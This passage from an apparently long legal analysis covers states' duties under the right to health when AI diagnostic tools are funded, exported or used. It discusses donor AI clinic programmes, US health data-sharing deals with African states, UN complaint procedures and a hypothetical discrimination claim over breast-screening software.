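| Control companies that the state can influence | General Comment 14, para 39; General Comment 25, para 84 | Making a developer check its product before exporting it |
| Impose no embargo on medical equipment | General Comment 14, para 41 | Exempting diagnostic software and its updates from sanctions |
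| Share the benefits of science | General Comment 25, paras 80 and 83 | Affordable access for the country whose patients' images trained the tool |

The rule on embargoes matters more for software than for machines, because a program that runs on a server abroad can stop working the day a foreign government imposes sanctions, while an X-ray machine keeps working. The Committee also says in paragraph 41 that states should never restrict medical supplies as a means of political or economic pressure.

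### How binding the duties are

In General Comment 3, the Committee calls international cooperation "an obligation of all States", particularly those able to help others. It regularly urges rich governments to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, a long-standing UN target. Rich governments have usually supported the target in principle but denied that the Covenant requires it. In 2005, during UN talks on a complaints procedure, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Portugal and the Czech Republic described assistance as an important moral obligation but not a legal entitlement.

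The legal scholar Besson, in *International cooperation under the human right to science*, takes a position between the two. She accepts that the Covenant creates responsibilities to cooperate, but finds their content indeterminate. They fall only on states able to help, and states owe them to one another, so a patient could not invoke them. She argues that more demanding duties arise where the thing a right protects is itself transnational, as with health, because no state can protect its own people from a threat that crosses borders unless others cooperate. This argument works well for tuberculosis, but it gives a European state much less reason to pay for diabetic eye screening in Rwanda, because diabetes is not infectious.

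The duties not to do harm and to control companies seem easier to defend as law than a duty to give a set sum, since a state can meet them at little cost. The objection to them is that the Covenant's duties may apply only within a state's own territory. Unlike the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Covenant has no clause confining its duties to people within a state's territory or jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice suggested in 2004 that this may be because the rights are essentially territorial, though it still applied the Covenant to territory that a state occupied. A duty to regulate a company at home because of what it sells abroad goes further, and rests mainly on the Committee's interpretation.

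The Committee's rules do not bind the United States, where many of the largest donors and AI companies are based, but critics can still use those rules to judge American policy.

### Clinics that run on a grant

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a programme for primary care clinics in Africa. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*, they are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, starting in Rwanda, and hope to reach 1,000 clinics and surrounding communities by 2028. Medical Device Network reports that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will join over time. According to GeekWire, the tools are meant to help staff with intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages. Triage involves judging what may be wrong with the patient, so some of these are diagnostic tools.

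Other commitments are larger. According to a Quartz report quoted by Currier, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have announced $200 million over four years for health, education and economic mobility, with the largest share for health in low- and middle-income countries. Anthropic's part consists of credits for its Claude models and staff support. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. These sums may overlap.

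They arrive while other aid is shrinking. Global health aid fell by just under 27 per cent in 2025, according to a Gates Foundation estimate reported by Zawya. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that AI efficiencies cannot make up for the billions governments have cut. His claim is consistent with the earlier calculations of how many flagged patients reach treatment.

General Comment 14 also calls for assistance from "other actors in a position to assist", which would include foundations and companies, but the Committee cannot bind them. Rwanda is a party to the Covenant, so it owes its patients the same quality, non-discrimination and confidentiality whether it bought the tool or received it as a gift. If a European government funded a similar programme, it would also be acting on its own duty to assist.

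The hardest question is who will pay after the grant ends. The target of 1,000 clinics by 2028 does not settle who pays in 2029. Access to the model may be the smaller part of the bill. The language model cost four US cents per patient in the Kenyan trial. At that rate, a clinic with 20,000 visits a year would pay $800, and 1,000 such clinics would pay $800,000. But $50 million spread over 1,000 clinics and three years is about $16,700 per clinic per year. If a third of that went on computers, connections, technical support and checks, keeping the programme going would cost about $5.6 million a year.

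A ministry offered a grant for a diagnostic tool needs to test the tool locally and remain free to change supplier, just as it would if it were buying the tool. It could also ask the donor to train national staff to run the tool and monitor its errors, and to agree on when the government's own budget will take over and how much it will pay.

An open model, which the ministry can download and keep, would protect the ministry if a supplier raised its prices or withdrew. But the ministry would need its own servers and engineers to run it, which could easily cost more than four cents a patient. The best choice may therefore be to use a commercial model and keep a tested open one ready as a replacement.

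In General Comment 25, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights asks developed states to fund scientific education, research and training in developing countries, and to counter the effects of brain drain rather than encourage them. The departure of health workers could cost Africa about $1.4 trillion by 2063, according to modelling by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention cited by Medical Device Network. A government that recruits nurses from a country and then sends software to the clinics they left should also help train their replacements, because sending software meets only part of what the Committee describes.

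In the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), Suzman writes that AI's data, infrastructure and markets are concentrated in a handful of wealthy countries, and that progress depends on strengthening local capacity and supporting governments' own priorities. A published handover plan for each country would show whether the foundation follows those principles.

### Patient data that leaves the country

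A company may want a poor country's X-rays to train a program that the country later cannot afford. In her 2023 report, Mofokeng describes the extraction of data from the global South to the global North as continuing colonial dynamics. She objects that people often have not consented when their data move to servers elsewhere, and have no recourse when the data leak. This objection does not depend on her figure of more than 40 million "health data" harvested by private companies, which comes from a university press release. She does not explain whether the figure counts patients or records.

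The United States has rebuilt its health aid around agreements with individual governments. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries have signed since December 2025, for a total of $20 billion. Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*, reports that at least nine African states have also agreed to send health data and specimens within five days of a request. The United States may pass these on to as many as ten unnamed American organisations to develop diagnostics and treatments. The country that supplied the data would have to pay for any resulting treatments, and would receive them only if funds were available and "behind the U.S. government's domestic need".

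The agreements concern infectious diseases, and the terms Zimba describes do not mention AI. But "diagnostics" could include a program trained on the data, in which case the same terms would govern who could use it.

Ghana refused its proposed agreement in April 2026. The agreement would have run for five years but covered 25 years of health records, and the head of Ghana's data protection authority said ten American entities could have used the data without Ghana's prior approval, according to You and colleagues. Zimbabwe refused in February, partly because of the data terms, and in September the United States ended all its health assistance there. Zambia shelved its agreement in May, when the United States wanted it signed alongside a pact on critical minerals. In October Zambia announced a revised deal without the clauses on patient data and specimens, and its health minister put the American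 contribution at $1.5 billion over five years.

Kenya signed first, in December 2025. The United States committed $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). Civil society groups and a senator challenged the agreements in court. One petitioner, a consumer federation, argued that Kenyan courts and regulators would have no power to recall the data or oversee their use once the data left the country, as Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) reports. On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement void. The judge found that the government had not met constitutional requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability, according to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a summary by the Kenyan health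 rights organisation KELIN. The court also found the safeguards for sensitive medical information inadequate, according to allAfrica's *Kenya to Appeal Ruling Declaring US Health Deal Unconstitutional* (2026). The government will appeal, but says that it will comply in the meantime and that treatment will continue.

The American envoy defended the deal in November by saying that the patient data were anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). Anonymising records well reduces the danger to individual patients, such as those with HIV, but it does not change who benefits, because an X-ray trains a program just as well without the patient's name.

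The court applied Kenya's constitution, but the Covenant raises similar questions. Kenya owes its patients confidentiality, and in General Comment 14 the Committee asks states to give the right to health due attention in international agreements. A receiving state that had joined the Covenant would also have duties. In General Comment 25, the Committee says that bilateral agreements should enable developing countries to take part in producing scientific knowledge and to benefit from its applications. That is hard to reconcile with terms under which the country supplying the data benefits last. The Committee also asks states to share information about potential pathogens, which supports a rapid exchange of data during an outbreak. But it also expects the resulting knowledge and its applications to be shared, and Zimbabwe's spokesman complained that Washington had offered no epidemiological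 data in return.

Several arrangements could satisfy both sides. The ministry could keep the images on its own servers and let approved developers train their programs there. This would address much of the petitioner's point about recall. It could also ask for a copy of the finished program or a reduced price. Halving a price of 80 cents a reading would save $1 million over five years, at 500,000 readings a year. A ministry can include such terms only if it knows how the data will be used, so a clause that lets unnamed recipients develop unspecified products is a poor starting point.

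### When strict conditions cost lives

Strict conditions can also harm people. In the Kenyan case, allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) reports that the court lifted an earlier suspension of the deal because stopping it could disrupt treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria and irreversibly harm patients. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates similarly warns that introducing AI in Africa only after richer countries have benefited would deepen health inequality. Data restrictions can also make tools worse for the people the restrictions protect, since a program not trained on Kenyan X-rays is more prone to dataset shift in Kenya.

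This is a good argument against slow negotiation, but whether it justifies signing at once depends on the risks. Suppose X-ray software would find 200 more tuberculosis cases a year in a district, and a ministry needs six months to negotiate a price guarantee for a five-year programme. The delay would mean 100 missed diagnoses. If the ministry signs immediately and after a year the company raises the price beyond what the ministry can afford, the district would miss 800. Negotiating is therefore the better choice if the chance of such a price rise is greater than one in eight.

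Delaying a data-sharing agreement is a very different decision when the agreement also pays for HIV medicines, because every month of delay endangers people already in treatment. Data terms and treatment money therefore belong in separate agreements. Joining them gives the donor leverage unrelated to the merits of sharing data. Zambia got the data clauses removed and kept the money, but Zimbabwe lost its aid, so a small country cannot count on getting Zambia's result.

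A state that stops paying for treatment in another country because that country refuses to hand over patient data comes close to the economic pressure that the Committee condemns in paragraph 41. Ending aid is not an embargo in the ordinary sense, since Zimbabwe can still buy medicines and equipment. But a party to the Covenant that ended aid for this reason would at least have to arrange a transition long enough for patients to keep their treatment.

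### A tool approved in one country and sold in another

Suppose a company in a European state that has joined the Covenant sells its X-ray software to private clinics in a country with no working regulator for medical devices. The company tested the software in European hospitals, where few patients had tuberculosis and the X-ray machines were newer. In the clinics, the software misses four in ten people with tuberculosis.

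The importing state has the main duty to protect these patients. It could meet this duty through the local tests and lists of approved products described earlier. If it lacks the staff to run a test, it could ask other states for help.

The exporting state's duty is not fully settled. In paragraph 84 of General Comment 25, the Committee says that states must regulate and monitor multinational companies they can control, so that those companies exercise due diligence abroad as well. The paragraph does not mention exports of untested medical software. A state that knows its companies sell diagnostic tools could foresee that untested ones may fail abroad, and could prevent much of this with ordinary company law. Medical device law will often not help, since the European rules cover products placed on the EU market, and a program sold only elsewhere generally needs no European certificate.

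An exporting state could meet the duty by requiring the company to tell buyers which patients and machines it tested the software on, support a local test before clinics rely on it, and report serious faults to the importing country's authorities. The exporting state's regulator could also share its assessment of the product. A ban on exporting anything not yet tested in the buyer's country would be a mistake because it would keep useful equipment from patients, and a company would have little reason to pay for tests in a small market.

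If the company instead offers the software free to see how well it works, the clinics are taking part in research. In General Comment 25, the Committee holds that when researchers work in another country, their state of origin must guarantee the rights of everyone involved. The company could not avoid European ethical standards, such as the requirement of patient consent, by moving the trial abroad.

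Countries can also share the cost of testing. Ten ministries that each ran sputum tests on 1,000 coughing patients, at the $10.51 per test paid in South Africa and Lesotho, would spend about $105,000 in total. A joint study with 300 patients from each country would cost about $31,500. If one patient in ten had tuberculosis and the software found 80 per cent of the cases, the joint study would give a range of 75 to 84 per cent for the software's sensitivity. The range for any single country, with only 30 cases, would be 63 to 90 per cent. The study could reveal a product that fails everywhere but might miss one that fails in a single country, so a ministry whose clinics use unusual machines should still test more of its own patients.

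An international body could organise such studies. The World Health Organization already runs a Global Initiative on AI for Health with the UN agencies for telecommunications and intellectual property, and WHO's *Third meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health* (2026) announced a gathering in Hangzhou, China, that September. A rich state could contribute money, statisticians or laboratory supplies. Covering the whole $31,500 would cost it less than two clinic-years under the grant programme above.

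## Monitoring, complaints and remedies

Articles 16 and 17 of the Covenant require every party to report on the measures it has taken, and the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights examines those reports. People can also complain to the Committee about states that have joined a second treaty, the Optional Protocol. No international court hears patients' complaints under the Covenant, so enforcement otherwise depends on national courts, ombudsmen and regulators.

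### State reports

Reporting is slow. In February 2026, 49 reports were overdue, according to UN Geneva. Of these, 21 were from states that had never submitted one, and 15 of those were more than ten years late. About 40 other reports were waiting for the Committee, which reviewed four states that session. At four states a session and two sessions a year, clearing that backlog would take about five years. Reviewing all 173 parties would take more than 21 years, during which a diagnostic tool might go through dozens of versions.

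According to UN Geneva, eighteen states were late in reporting back on the Committee's urgent recommendations, and its working group can review only two such reports per session. The Committee's conclusions do not bind states. *A Compendium of United Nations Human Rights Treaty Bodies' Statements*, from GI-ESCR, an organisation that works on economic and social rights, describes them as competent, independent bodies' interpretations of how a state should carry out its obligations. The conclusions are most useful to people already pressing the government. A patients' group could send the Committee a ministry's own test results before a review, so that the experts can question the delegation about them in public.

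### Indicators and impact assessments

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights treats a national health strategy that includes indicators and benchmarks as a core obligation (General Comment 14, paragraph 43(f)). An indicator is a measure, such as the share of patients flagged by X-ray software who then have a sputum test, and a benchmark is the target for it. The Committee and the state are supposed to agree on targets during one review and check them at the next, five years later. Reviews now come much less often, so a ministry needs to publish its own figures every year.

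An average can hide the groups that are missing out. Suppose a fifth of flagged patients live in remote districts, where 65 per cent have the sputum test, compared with 90 per cent in the towns. The average is 85 per cent, and the ministry could raise it to 92 per cent by improving testing only in the towns. This is why paragraph 57 requires states to break indicators down by the prohibited grounds of discrimination. In its *Concluding observations on the seventh periodic report* (2025), which concern the Netherlands, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights asked for data on health outcomes and access by sex, age, disability, ethnicity, migration status and region.

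An impact assessment takes place before the tool reaches patients. Article 12 does not mention one, but the Committee increasingly recommends them in other fields. It asked the Netherlands to assess the human rights effects of its aid programmes. In its *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of Australia* (2026), the Committee asked for published, independent assessments of the plan for nuclear-powered submarines and prior consultation with the affected communities. A ministry planning to use software in breast screening could do the same by testing it on local women from each population group, consulting women and radiologists, comparing the alternatives, and publishing its decision and reasons before introducing the software.

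The assessment also records what the ministry knew, which could later help a patient sue it. Officials may therefore prefer not to ask how often the software misses cancer in a minority group. But not asking could itself be a violation under paragraph 52 of the Committee's General Comment 14, which covers failure to monitor the right to health, for example by not identifying indicators and benchmarks. General Comment 14 is not binding, however, and a national court may still want proof that the ministry knew or should have known of the problem.

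### Complaints under the Optional Protocol

UN Geneva reported in February 2026 that only 31 of the 173 parties to the Covenant accept complaints, and Verdragenbank's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* gives the same number. They include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Argentina, but not Kenya, Rwanda, Sweden or the United Kingdom. A woman screened with AI in Germany could therefore complain to the Committee, but a woman in the Swedish programme could not.

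The Optional Protocol to the ICESCR, in force since 5 May 2013, allows individuals and groups under a state party's jurisdiction to complain to the Committee that the state has violated their Covenant rights. Someone else may complain for them, normally with their consent. Complainants must first exhaust domestic remedies, unless these take unreasonably long, and must usually submit the complaint within a year of doing so. The events must have happened after the Protocol took effect for that state, or have continued after that date.

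Under Article 8(4) of the Optional Protocol, the Committee considers whether the steps the state took were reasonable, bearing in mind that the state may choose from "a range of possible policy measures". The Committee therefore does not ask whether it would have bought different software. In its 2007 statement on the obligation to take steps, it said it would consider whether measures were deliberate, concrete and targeted, whether the state used its discretion without discrimination, how quickly the state acted, whether it chose the option that least restricts Covenant rights, and whether it took account of disadvantaged people.

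The Committee's findings, called views, are not formally binding, but the state must consider them and reply in writing within six months. Five states (Belgium, El Salvador, Finland, Portugal and San Marino) have also made declarations accepting inquiries into grave or systematic violations. An inquiry suits a faulty national programme better than a single patient's complaint does.

By February 2026 the Committee had made 236 final decisions. It found a violation in 22 cases and no violation in three. Another 31 decisions concerned admissibility, and the Committee discontinued the remaining 180 cases. Complainants usually win if the Committee reaches the merits, but most complaints don't get that far. All 42 complaints it dealt with in February 2026 concerned housing in Spain or Italy. In *S.C. and G.P. v. Italy* (2019), one of its few decisions on health, the Committee found that transferring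 an embryo into a woman without her valid consent had breached Article 12.

### What courts and other bodies have decided about health care

The most useful reasoning on the right to health comes from outside the Covenant system, including two leading cases from South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court decided them under the national constitution, years before South Africa joined the Covenant in 2015.

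Thiagraj Soobramoney had chronic kidney failure and needed regular dialysis to stay alive. A public hospital in Durban did not have enough machines, so it gave regular dialysis only to patients eligible for a kidney transplant, and his heart disease ruled him out. In 1997, shortly before he died, South Africa's Constitutional Court dismissed his claim for dialysis. It held that long-term dialysis was not emergency treatment, and that courts should be slow to interfere with health authorities' rational, good-faith decisions about scarce resources.

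The government lost the second case, *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign*, in 2002. One dose of nevirapine for the mother and one for the baby reduced the risk of her passing on HIV at birth. The government limited the drug to two research sites in each province, although the manufacturer had offered it free for five years. Officials cited doubts about safety and a shortage of counselling. The court found the restriction unreasonable because mothers and babies elsewhere were going without a cheap, approved drug that their clinics could have given them. It ordered the government to lift the restriction without delay.

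The difference between the two cases is that the hospital had no spare machine, while the government was holding back something it could provide.

A state may also have hired someone else to provide the care. In 2002, Alyne da Silva Pimentel, a poor Afro-Brazilian woman six months pregnant, went to a private health centre with severe nausea and abdominal pain. The centre sent her home. When she returned, staff found that the fetus had died, induced delivery, and waited about 14 hours before operating to remove the afterbirth. She was later moved to a public hospital, where she lay largely unattended in a corridor until she died.

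Brazil argued that a private health centre, not the state, was responsible for failures in the care Alyne da Silva Pimentel Teixeira received before her death. In 2011 the UN committee that monitors the women's rights convention (CEDAW) rejected this argument. It held that a state is directly responsible for private institutions when it outsources medical services to them, and must always regulate and monitor private care. It also found discrimination based on her sex, African descent and low income, and recommended that Brazil compensate her family and improve maternity care. The committee considered the complaint before the family's civil case had finished because that case had gone on for years without a decision.

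In *Poblete Vilches v. Chile* (2018), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the first time on health as a separate right under the American Convention. In 2001, doctors at a public hospital in Santiago operated on Vinicio Poblete Vilches, aged 76, without valid consent and discharged him early. He returned that year needing intensive care and a ventilator, got neither, and died. The court drew on the Committee's elements of availability, accessibility, acceptability and quality, and held Chile responsible. It ordered compensation, a public acknowledgement and staff training in the care of older people.

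The judgment also explains how to establish causation when the fault is an omission. The court considers how likely it is that the missing care would have interrupted the chain of events leading to the harm, and the same question arises with a missed diagnosis.

Brazil, Chile and South Africa have not accepted the complaints procedure of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Chile has signed the Optional Protocol but not ratified it, and Brazil and South Africa do not appear on Verdragenbank's list for the Protocol.

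### One clinician's mistake or a faulty service

If a radiologist misses a tumour, even in a well-run service, the patient may have a malpractice claim under national law, which usually requires her to show that the radiologist fell below the professional standard and that this caused her harm. A complaint about the right to health instead concerns the state's own conduct, such as how it chose, tested, staffed and supervised the service.

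The European Court of Human Rights distinguished individual medical error from systemic failure in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), which the Council of Europe's handbook on human rights and AI cites. The applicant's husband died after a nasal operation led to meningitis and a series of hospital stays. The court held that a state with proper rules in place does not violate the right to life merely because a professional makes an error of judgement. Except where staff knowingly deny emergency treatment, an applicant must show that a systemic fault caused the harm and that the authorities knew or should have known about the fault. The court still found a violation because Portugal's proceedings into the death had been too slow and ineffective.

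It is often unclear whom to sue for malpractice when AI is involved. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes the head of the Coalition for Health AI as saying that in most American states the health care provider remains liable when a tool is used. The American Medical Association wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the risk. That proposal makes sense for unequal accuracy, because the seller and the health ministry can see that the software misses more cancers in one ethnic group, while a doctor looking at one mammogram cannot.

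### No ruling found on AI in diagnosis

A search for court and treaty body decisions from 2024 to 2026 found none on whether using AI in diagnosis had breached a patient's right to health. The search covered few national courts and no ombudsmen, so such decisions may exist.

The closest statements by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights concern welfare benefits. On the Netherlands, the Committee was concerned that the authorities had not fully prevented or addressed institutional racism and socioeconomic discrimination in the benefits system, including in automated profiling to detect fraud. It recommended stronger oversight so that profiling tools do not reinforce discrimination. On Australia, it recalled the Robodebt scheme, in which automated decisions led to unlawful debt recovery and significant hardship, and recommended a legal framework to make automated decisions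 on benefits transparent and open to an effective remedy. Its paragraphs on health in the two countries do not mention AI.

These conclusions show that the Committee treats algorithmic discrimination as an issue under the Covenant. They do not show how it would judge a diagnostic tool that works less well for one group but still finds more disease in that group than the previous method did. Such a tool is harder to condemn than a fraud program that wrongly accuses people and takes away money they were entitled to.

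Court cases on software mostly concern private disputes. In a Stanford policy brief, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, in health care and elsewhere. In one American case about software for preventing heart disease, the court relied on a licence that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. A ministry that signs a similar licence may take on the seller's share of the risk.

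In May 2026 a German appeal court held a beauty-treatment company responsible for its chatbot's false answers about its doctors' qualifications. The court treated the answers as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. The judgment is not final and applies competition law, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). But a health service that blamed its chatbot for a wrong answer could also face the argument that the answer was its own conduct.

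### An invented complaint

Suppose a state that has joined the Optional Protocol runs a public breast screening programme. The ministry has replaced its human readers with software, and radiologists now see only the mammograms that the software flags. Before the change, the ministry tested the software on 100 women with cancer from the majority (group A) and 100 from an ethnic minority (group B). The software missed 8 cancers in group A and 25 in group B. Human readers had been missing 30 in each group.

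Ms K belongs to group B. The programme wrote to tell her that her mammogram showed no sign of cancer. Fourteen months later a doctor found a tumour that had spread to her lymph nodes.

She has to start with a claim against the ministry in the national courts. She should argue discrimination and the right to health there as well as negligence, or the Committee may find that she never gave those courts a chance to decide these points. Making these arguments may be difficult where the Covenant has little place in national law. The Committee noted in 2025 that Dutch courts had given it no example of anyone invoking the Covenant directly. An ombudsman may be quicker and cheaper, and General Comment 14 says that ombudsmen should address violations of the right, but a complaint to one does not normally replace going to court.

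If she loses, her complaint to the Committee could cover each of the state's duties.

| Duty | Her argument | Her evidence | The state's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | The letter reassured her without saying that the software misses a quarter of cancers in her group | The letter and the test report | No screening letter can promise that a woman is well |
| Protect | The ministry let the seller supply the tool without requiring it to narrow the gap | The contract and the regulator's file | The product was certified, and the ministry tested it locally |
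| Fulfil | Radiologists could have rechecked the images that the software cleared in group B | Staffing and budget records | The software finds more cancers than the readers did, in both groups |
| Non-discrimination | A neutral procedure serves group B worse | The test results for each group | The gap is the price of a large overall gain |

The gap is easy to prove. With 100 cancers in each group, the true share missed could be from 18 to 34 per cent in group B and from 4 to 15 per cent in group A. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation. Getting the report may be harder, so it matters that the Committee puts the burden of proof on the authorities when only they know the facts.

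Causation depends on what the state should have done instead. The state's strongest point is that if it had kept the human readers, Ms K's cancer would have been slightly more likely to go unnoticed, since they missed 30 in 100 and the software missed 25. If the software had been as accurate for group B as for group A, it would have found 17 of the 25 cancers it missed, or 68 per cent, but the ministry could not simply order such a product. The fairest comparison is with the recheck, which the ministry could have introduced and did not. If readers would have found 9 to 17 of the 25, the chance that they would have found hers is 36 to 68 per cent.

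Her own mammogram can show better than these averages whether a recheck would have found the tumour. Radiologists who know that a woman had cancer tend to see it, so her lawyer should mix her image with a hundred others and ask ten radiologists to read them all without being told that she had cancer. If eight of the ten mark hers as suspicious, a recheck would probably have found the tumour.

She would still have to show that finding the cancer earlier would have helped. If her doctors put the chance that earlier treatment would have prevented its spread at 60 per cent, multiplying that by the 80 per cent chance that a reader would have caught the cancer gives 48 per cent. A national court that requires a probability above 50 per cent would probably reject a claim for the spread, though it might compensate her for the delay. Some courts also compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

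A complaint about the service depends less on that calculation. Ms K must show that the violation affected her, but it should be enough that she was screened by a service the ministry knew was worse for her group. The Committee has not decided such a case, so this is an inference from its test of reasonable steps.

The state would say, correctly, that it may choose among policies and that its choice saved lives, but the complaint is about what it did after seeing the test results. In the earlier example, rechecking the cleared images from group B took about a sixth of the readers' old workload. If the ministry still employed radiologists with time to do this, the case resembles the nevirapine one, and I would expect Ms K to win. If the country had only three radiologists, all busy with images that the software had flagged, the case looks more like the dialysis one. The ministry would then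 need to show that it had set its priorities rationally and had a plan for narrowing the gap.

The result would also change if the ministry had not known about the gap. It could not be accused of ignoring test results, but it would have to explain why it never ran a test. If the software were equally accurate for both groups and the ministry had tested and supervised it properly, Ms K would probably have no claim under the right to health, because any screening service misses some cancers. If a private company ran the programme for the ministry, the state could not pass the blame to the company under the reasoning in the Brazilian case.

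General Comment 14 lists restitution, compensation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition as remedies. Nothing can restore the 14 months, but the state could pay for Ms K's treatment, compensate her and publicly admit the failure. Guarantees of non-repetition would be the most important remedy for other women. One radiologist checking 40 images an hour could recheck the 1,735 cleared images in the earlier example in about 43 hours, and could find 9 to 17 cancers. The ministry should also tell women in group B about the gap and set a date for closing it.

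All this could take years, and the programme would go on screening women in the meantime. The Protocol lets the Committee ask a state for interim measures in exceptional cases, to prevent irreparable harm to the people complaining. Such measures would come too late for Ms K's diagnosis, but women in group B who are due for screening could ask for the recheck to start at once. They would have to persuade the Committee that a known risk makes them victims before any of them has been misdiagnosed.
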